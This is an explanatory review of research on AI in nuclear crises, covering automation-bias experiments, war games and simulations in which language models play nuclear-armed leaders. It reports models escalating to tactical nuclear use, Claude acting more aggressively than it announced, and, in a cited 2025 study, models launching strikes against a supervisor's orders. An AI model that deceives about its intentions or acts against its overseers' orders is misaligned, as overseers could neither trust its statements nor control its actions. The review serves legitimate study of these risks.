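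Outsiders can help correct false claims when neither side trusts the other's word. Two days after the ceasefire, Indian accounts used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic and a forged government letter to claim that a radiation leak had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. Other reports placed the leak at Kirana Hills, where people have long suspected that Pakistan keeps nuclear weapons. NewsMeter's *No, Pakistan government did not confirm radiation leak after Operation Sindoor* quotes an Indian air marshal's denial of having struck the site, but a denial from the alleged attacker was bound to carry limited weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statement that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation, recorded by Soch Fact Check, was more convincing. It came on 15 May, about three days after the rumour began, a delay that would have been far too long on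 the morning of the Nur Khan strike.

South Asian Voices has published a proposal for media reform, regulation of AI, and cooperation between countries on access to factual information during crises. One way to begin would be a standing arrangement with the agency to answer such rumours within hours.

A quick online search is a poor substitute for these channels. NTI's *Fake news, real consequences* describes a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. Anyone who searched for "Romania nuclear weapons" found the story at the top of the results, above the denials.

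Dumbacher wants better crisis communications, noting that Washington has no hotline to Beijing like the one to Moscow. Dumbacher recommends that US intelligence agencies track where AI-derived material came from, and that the conference calls before a nuclear decision use only verified and unaltered data. Dumbacher also suggests that presidents could be required to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to give intelligence staff time to validate the information behind it. Such a delay would usually do little harm, because a president considering a first strike does not have to act before incoming missiles land.

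## Experiments on how people use AI advice in a crisis

Extra time to check the evidence helps a president only if people will overrule software when it is wrong and believe it when it is right. They may defer to it too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the software is more reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

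*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as a false warning, and errors of omission when they do nothing because the software raised no alarm. An officer who overlooked an offer to negotiate because a summary left it out would make an error of omission.

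Both failings have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, although people were in the loop both times. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, blame a mix of human and technical failures that left the crews unable to understand or control a highly automated system. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite case, in which the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

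### Why a human in the loop may add little

A human reviewer improves on software only by approving correct reports more often than wrong ones. Suppose software produces 100 reports and ten are wrong. An officer who approves 90% without regard to the evidence will pass about nine wrong reports and 81 correct ones. An officer who rejects 90%, also without regard to the evidence, will pass about one wrong report and nine correct ones. In both cases about one approved report in ten is wrong, the same proportion as before the review.

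Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, fear that leaders will formally stay in the loop but merely endorse output they can neither understand nor check. The article introduces 13 papers on AI and the decision to go to war. It has no experiment or sample of its own, so its claims about automation bias rest on other people's research.

Erskine and Miller also doubt that there will be a single loop. Each of the 18 US intelligence organisations might use its own AI, so a president could receive conflicting assessments. They expect this to make matters worse. But disagreement can be useful, as it was in 1979 when the radar and satellite stations contradicted the central computer. The president would not see the disagreement if someone had already merged the assessments into one.

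### A test modelled on the 1983 alarm

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position similar to Petrov's in 1983. Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea was about to launch, and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the experimenter had manipulated, but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

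After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | What participants saw in the first four crises | Share who launched in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Warning indicators only | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | Assessments that proved reliable | 31.4% |
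| AI with one failure | The same, except for one absurdly high assessment of a low-risk crisis | 9.1% |

People with the reliable AI launched more than three times as often as people without it and rated the danger higher. A single earlier failure almost eliminated the effect on launches.

The percentages correspond to 11 people out of 35, three out of 34 and four out of 44. The experiment is fair evidence that the reliable AI had an effect, but the groups were so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 41 percentage points.

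The experiment also doesn't show that participants deferred to the AI because it was a machine. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and participants might have trusted an analyst with a good record just as much. Their trust wasn't foolish, since the AI had been reliable four times in a row. But it is worrying because the AI had used only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves.

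Unlike Petrov, the participants had to decide whether to launch, and they had plenty of readable evidence they could use to contradict the computer. Nearly seven in ten of those with the reliable AI refused to launch. A human in the loop would therefore have stopped most of the mistaken strikes in this experiment, but about a third would have gone ahead.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

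The larger studies use a simpler task. Participants look at a picture of an aircraft for ten seconds or less and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it is friendly or hostile. They then receive a recommendation, which may be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and can change their answer. The researchers tell them either that the adviser has been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training are still under way.

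In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran this experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

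That is a reasonable explanation, but the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how much people relied on AI but not whether they relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. They looked at the effects of good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

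| Outcome with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the matched public to follow wrong advice. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. But they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched public hardly responded to this.

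Kahn and colleagues describe the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that distrust is far more common than automation bias. The counts cast doubt on this. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI should have advised them in about 520. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. Cadets whose first answer was right had no reason to change it, and counting them as distrustful would greatly inflate the figure. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

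The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as causes, but they surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had seen a chatbot make a mistake. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the public's 52%. The analysis adjusted for this and for the cadets' AI background but could not adjust for the three years between the surveys.

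None of these experiments tested errors of omission. Participants always received an alarm or a recommendation that they could accept or reject, so the results don't show whether people stop looking when the software reports nothing.

### War games with officials and experts

In a real crisis, officials argue with one another before they decide, and a war game can reproduce some of this. Jacquelyn Schneider directs war games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and has run a series on AI and crisis escalation for several years. In an interview with the institution, she said a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

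*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a game from this programme with 214 players in 48 teams. The players came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities. They played advisers to an American president during a 2026 standoff near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Their first task was to set rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had been trained.

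Neither variation had a significant effect on the teams' choices. This could mean experts pay too little attention to reliability, which would be a serious weakness in people who supervise AI. But each comparison had only about 24 teams in each group, so the game could have missed a moderate effect. The teams' choices did depend on whether China seemed to want to escalate after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

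The journalist Joshua Keating played a version in late 2025 with congressional-style staff and China specialists from both American parties, who acted as senior Chinese military leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes an AI hub that could coordinate a whole fleet's defences and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a human to approve the hub's fire and kept that requirement as the crisis worsened. The hub then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of those aboard.

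The accident was part of the script, so this does not prove that human approval is useless. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the president likewise used the weapon regardless of what the players had recommended. Such games show how much control officials say they would give up and how they react after an accident, but they can't show how often an approval step would prevent one.

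The AI in both versions was also a weapon system rather than an adviser. A tabletop exercise on NC3 is more relevant to AI advice, and its players, if anything, trusted the AI too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports that participants strikingly discounted information from AI decision-support tools and had more confidence in human sources.

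This seems to contradict the thesis experiment, but the results may differ because the thesis participants had watched the AI make four reliable forecasts before it failed. Players in tabletop exercises use an unfamiliar tool with no such record. If that explains the difference, the distrust that officials show today is weak evidence of how they will behave after using a system successfully for years.

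Other games suggest that AI matters less to experienced officials than the rest of the crisis does. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes randomised games in early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience. The level of AI capability in the scenario had no observable effect on their strategies. Schneider's earlier paper on cyber threats to nuclear command, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, emphasises the role of confidence, and perhaps misplaced certainty, in strategic stability, rather than uncertainty and fear. If this is right, an AI that made leaders too sure a cyberattack would succeed would be a greater worry than one that confused them.

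### Experts compared with language models

Schneider, quoted in Futurism, has heard some senior commanders ask for an AI that could study war game results and tell them the solution during a crisis. Such a tool would be useful only if its choices resembled those of good human advisers or were better in ways people could recognise.

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the Taiwan game, with the same briefing and options as the human teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Compared with the experts, all three models more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

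The models also responded differently to the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o only became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. The simulated discussions were also oddly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A president who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would get little real disagreement.

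These models are several generations out of date, so their particular preferences no longer matter much. The differences among them still matter because an officer may learn over months when to trust one model, and an upgrade could suddenly make that experience misleading.

A smaller comparison found the humans more aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game in which two American committees, one of people and one run by GPT-4, managed the crisis at the same time. According to NSI, the security institute at George Mason University that published the report, the people repeatedly raised the stakes and showed they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. Each committee played only one game, so the result may reflect the particular people who took part. Still, it counts against a general rule that AI advice is more warlike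 than human advice.

NSI has since tested AI in the role of the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. NSI was assessing whether the AI behaved realistically, so the game adds little about how people use AI advice.

### Who can stand in for a president

Each kind of participant resembles someone in the nuclear system, but none closely resembles the president. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of a public sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not people in the White House. Participants in the thesis experiment did a warning analyst's work and then made a president's decision. Schneider's players acted as advisers, a role many of them might one day hold.

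Leaders and the public can respond differently to the same scenario. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated threats, automation made a Russian nuclear threat more believable to the British public but not significantly more believable to members of Parliament. The 31.4% in the thesis experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate for presidents. About two thirds of its participants said they had no relevant expertise, and no lives depended on their decisions.

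A real decision might involve less automation bias than an experiment, because people think harder when the stakes are enormous and senior officials may be more reluctant than the general public to use nuclear weapons. But it might involve more, because stress and time pressure impair judgement, a real system would combine thousands of indicators instead of 25, and its users might have relied on it for years without seeing a serious failure.

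A president would also consult other people. If three officers each had a 31.4% chance of accepting the false warning and judged it independently, all three would accept it only about 3% of the time. But officers who look at the same screen do not judge independently, and a junior officer may defer to a general as well as to the software.

The experiments also differed from real briefings by telling participants that the advice came from an AI. In the case of the Chinese ship, commanders received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, so their trust or distrust of AI could not affect how they read it. A president who hears a general summarise AI output would be in a similar position.

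*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues that much of what people believe about AI and nuclear decisions rests on theory and historical analogy, and recommends that governments fund experimental war games. These games have simplified rules, so researchers can run them dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the discussion after a game can reveal why players ignored one source and believed another, which a survey rarely does. However, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that human war games have small samples and don't control for players' backgrounds. Running more games would increase the sample size, but the number of former national security advisers who could be recruited is limited.

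### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Letting people see the software fail during training has the best direct support, which comes from the thesis experiment. Older research on automation fits this result. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate warning system may therefore need more deliberate failures in its exercises. It is unclear how long the effect of the training would last, or whether the people who had seen a failure would also have dismissed a correct warning.

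The evidence for general education about AI is weaker. The cadets' results are encouraging, but students were not assigned to West Point at random. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found also suggests that a short course could backfire by making people who know nothing about AI overconfident.

Telling the cadets how thoroughly a system had been tested improved their choices. Anyone describing nuclear warning software honestly, though, would have to tell users that nobody has tested it on a real attack.

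Depp and Scharre propose more careful wording. If software detects that a missile is taking on fuel, it should report "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch", which is already a conclusion. This is sensible and easy to do, but they offer no test of it. Showing a probability may not be enough by itself. The AI in the thesis experiment gave a 67% chance of a launch, which left a one-in-three chance that none was coming, yet nearly a third of the people who had learned to trust it still struck first.

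They also ask whether officers should see the raw data behind a recommendation. The thesis participants had all of it, but it did not reliably protect them, perhaps because they had less than two minutes to read it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, written explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and designs that make people verify the output independently work best.

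Depp and Scharre also suggest using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, much as the United States already wants confirmation from two kinds of sensor. The systems would have to be kept apart, because a second model that can read the first one's conclusion may simply repeat it. In the thesis experiment, language models were given the participants' role ten times in each condition, and AI advice made a difference to what they did. In the final crisis, GPT-4 never launched without AI advice but launched four times with the reliable AI, and GPT-3.5 went from no launches to nine.

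Warning officers could take the same precaution by recording their own estimate before they see the AI's, which would take perhaps a minute. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas those in the thesis experiment saw the AI's assessment along with the evidence. None of these experiments compared the two procedures, so whether answering first would make officers more willing to contradict the AI is untested.

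## Language models in simulated crises and the nuclear taboo

The experiments on AI advice tested whether people accept a recommendation, but advice could also change what they consider acceptable. If planners often saw software propose nuclear strikes in calm, technical language, they might gradually stop seeing them as unthinkable. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which language models play the leaders. These have produced alarming headlines, but their implications for people are unclear.

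### Why no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because it also held back against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam. In her account, a norm against using them developed after Hiroshima, and officials came to see nuclear use as wrong, and not only harmful to American interests. Some officials resented the norm. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons.

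Others attribute the same record to prudence. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, atomic bombs would have done little against guerrillas in a jungle, and using them might have encouraged other countries to do the same. A leader who held back for these reasons would use a nuclear weapon if the benefits ever looked large enough.

Luck may also have played a part. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the norm may be more fragile than it looks. If each year carried the same independent risk, 80 years without nuclear use would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 3.7%.

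Surveys suggest that much of the public's reluctance to use nuclear weapons is prudence, because support rises when a nuclear strike is more likely to work than a conventional one. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to. Approval also varies a lot between surveys. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to end a ground war, roughly twice the share in Slovic and Lin's similar experiment.

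A nuclear taboo could restrain a government even without majority public support if presidents and their advisers shared it. Surveys of the public are weak evidence of whether they do.

If prudence keeps leaders from using nuclear weapons, AI would do harm mainly by making a strike look less risky or more effective than it is. If a taboo restrains them, the words software uses to describe nuclear weapons could do harm too, even when all its estimates are correct.

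### The King's College London study

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and the weaker army, while the other had 347 warheads and 140 army divisions. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

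On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

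The table shows how often each model reached Payne's four nuclear thresholds. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

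Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent mistakes and technical failures. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of these games and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical threshold in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

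The games with deadlines also had different plots, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which four models played the same game with and without a known last round. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and in every game that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds. A player who attacks in the last round cannot be punished later. The test did not involve nuclear weapons, but it makes Payne's deadline effect more believable. When the models could communicate, the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5%.

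Payne also reports deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a game approached nuclear use, its actions were more aggressive than announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Claude's written reasoning sometimes described this as exploiting a rival's expectations. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. But every turn called for a public announcement and a private action, which made bluffing an obvious option.

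The models could choose from 30 actions, eight of which were concessions ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. They chose none of the eight in 21 games. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear strikes and threats rarely made the other side back down. After a model chose an action at or above the tactical threshold, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in four of 28 cases.

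### What the 95% counts

Press reports of the study focused on a single figure, 95%. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that leading models "launched nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crisis scenarios". *New Scientist*, quoted by Slashdot, reported that the models had used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline and to tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

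In 20 of the paper's 21 games (95%), both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 20 games, at least one side reached 450 on Payne's scale, the level of a limited tactical strike. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

Actions at 450 or above include several kinds of strike, but also a threat against cities, at 850, and a final warning, at 950, which involve no nuclear explosion. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would therefore seem to count as having used tactical weapons. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat though no state had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these occurred in separate games and no nuclear strike followed, the number of games with a nuclear strike would fall from 20 to 17,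 or 81% of games.

Some of the strikes may also have been accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of moving up by one to three steps, and a single step turned a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The paper does not give the number of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

The 95% is also a share of games, not decisions, and an average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 9% chance of crossing the tactical threshold, about 95% of games would include at least one crossing. The 95% figure is therefore compatible with models that stay below the threshold in about 91% of their decisions. This is still far more nuclear use than in any real crisis since 1945.

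### Earlier and later tests

Rivera and colleagues ran an earlier set of simulations in 2024. In each one, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, one of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, ran eight "nation agents". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took a violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

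The largest test so far is more reassuring about nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

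The answers were also inconsistent. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

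In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a game in which launching was always the winning move. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate, and the instructions stressed winning without mentioning civilians or morality. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Five of the nine models then launched in most runs whatever the circumstances, even when their side was already certain to win.

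GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies of nuclear decisions, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in each of many varied crises | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 appearances |
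| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached it in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One choice against a rival that could not retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

These figures measure different things, since a long game offers more opportunities to use nuclear weapons than a single question. That difference does not explain the large gap between the first and last rows, because both concern single choices. It makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 willing or unwilling to use nuclear weapons without describing the situation. The studies also tested particular versions of models, which developers replace quickly.

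### How much the set-up explains

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted by McGowan in *AI and Nukes*, emphasises that the King's study did not instruct the models to escalate or to win at all costs. That is true of direct instructions, but some of the text the models read favoured nuclear use. In one of Payne's scenarios, they read that whoever struck first would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in that scenario, which is roughly what the text recommended. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion posted by nick238 also quotes a complaint that the study's published code contains a note to the models describing nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools".

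None of the nine open-ended games used that scenario's wording, yet in eight of them at least one side still reached the tactical threshold, so the wording cannot explain everything. Those games did put other pressure on the models, such as warnings that they would lose their allies if they backed down.

The rules also rewarded escalation. A leader who gave up territory to prevent a nuclear war would have moved closer to losing, and civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. This largely explains why no model surrendered. It explains less well why no model made even small concessions, because a symbolic gesture ranked only slightly below returning forces to their starting positions.

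Nobody has run the same games with people, so it is hard to conclude that the models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. Payne compares the models with real leaders since 1945, who knew that real people would die. Human players also launch nuclear weapons in video games, where nothing is at stake. An expert quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* suggests AI models may not understand stakes as people do, which may be true, but a simulation without real stakes cannot show it.

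The models' training text is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve and contains little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the public record.

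Touchent's results fit this explanation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese ones. In a further test with all the instructions in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But the Japanese effect appeared only in the Claude models and one of Google's, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

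Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had primed the models. Given the same descriptions of the two countries, the three models behaved very differently, and each kept its distinctive style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that overall nuclear use would stay as high under different rules.

Payne accepts that nobody is about to give a language model authority over nuclear weapons, but argues in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the models are worth studying because they are starting to support human strategists and will soon take part in combat decisions at lower levels of conflict. For those uses, the study's strongest lesson is that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. The results of Jensen and colleagues support this lesson, which does not depend on how realistic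 Payne's games were.

### Whether such simulations help planners

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames are used to study human judgement, while games between models provide data about models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and sort the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions.

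Leo Keay takes a more favourable view in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Keay runs hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. They are meant to map how a war might escalate and to expose planners' assumptions, not to predict what will happen. In the simulations, the first nuclear use tends to come when a country is about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its survival is in danger. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and most wars end in stalemate or bargaining.

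Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Keay gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so its output may partly repeat what people had already concluded. Still, a plausible route to nuclear use that begins before national survival is threatened would be useful to a planner who had assumed that only such a threat could lead to it. The route only has to be possible to be useful in this way, and the planner can judge whether it is without trusting the model's probabilities.

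The same simulations could also do harm. If limited nuclear use repeatedly ends in a stalemate in them, a planner may start to think of it as manageable, although no two nuclear powers have ever fought a limited nuclear war.

### How the taboo could erode in people

Jensen and colleagues cite warnings that arsenal modernisation, the unravelling of arms control and repeated nuclear threats are already weakening the nuclear taboo. They add that decision-support tools could weaken it further if they offer nuclear threats as readily as these models did. AI could lead to nuclear war in this way only if several things happened in turn.

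| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planners use language models to explore nuclear crises | Researchers do, but how far governments do is not public |
| The models often propose nuclear options | Good for threats; for actual use, it depends on the set-up |
| They describe those options in neutral terms | Fairly good, from the models' written reasoning |
| People who read such advice repeatedly become more accepting of nuclear use | No direct test |
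| People feel less responsible for a strike that software proposed | Conjecture |
| A leader orders a strike that he or she would otherwise have rejected | Conjecture |

Payne found that Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear strikes in neutral language, as practical instruments, and expressed no horror at them. In Touchent's English-language runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning included moral words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 runs without them. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Touchent also did not test whether people who read advice without such words are more likely to approve a strike.

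*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s almost entirely avoided moral language when writing about nuclear war. Moral judgements still emerged when people played RAND's Cold War game in person. If language models played the games and people read only the results, planners might lose those moments of reflection. This worry is reasonable, but it is inferred from a single historical case.

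Simulations can also strengthen people's aversion to nuclear war. In 1983, the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach writes that the game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But those participants had played the game themselves, and someone who reads a summary of 500 automated runs, in which a nuclear strike is one line in a table, may react quite differently.

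The closest evidence about people is Slovic and Lin's survey, in which seeing two nuclear options side by side made participants more willing to choose one. Participants answered only once, so the survey does not show that repeated exposure would change their beliefs permanently.

The idea that AI would weaken people's sense of responsibility has even less support. A president might find it easier to approve a strike that software had proposed, staff had refined and lawyers had cleared. But nuclear planning already divides the work among many people, and none of these studies tested whether adding software changes how responsible they feel.

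Researchers could test whether repeated exposure to neutrally worded advice makes officers more willing to approve a nuclear strike. For example, they could ask military officers to work through 20 simulated crises over several weeks, giving half of them neutral advice and the other half the same advice with a description of the likely victims. They could then compare how much each group's willingness changed. If neutral advice increased it, designers could require software to describe the human consequences of every nuclear option it lists. A death toll alone might not be enough, since a much higher toll reduced support only a little in Slovic and Lin's survey.

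## Expert forecasts, rankings and how the pathways combine

Experiments, incidents and simulations can show how one step towards nuclear war might happen, but not how likely the war is. Several research groups have asked specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate that probability directly. The estimates differ enormously, and very few isolate AI's contribution.

### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

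The largest such study is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the nuclear-risk programme Open Nuclear Network. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts among them had all worked on nuclear policy for years. The "superforecasters" had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting contests, or had since shown equal skill.

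| Group | Participants | Median forecast | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

It is unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within six months, while this question covers two decades. The experts know the subject better, but people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. Few of the experts came from eastern Europe or east Asia.

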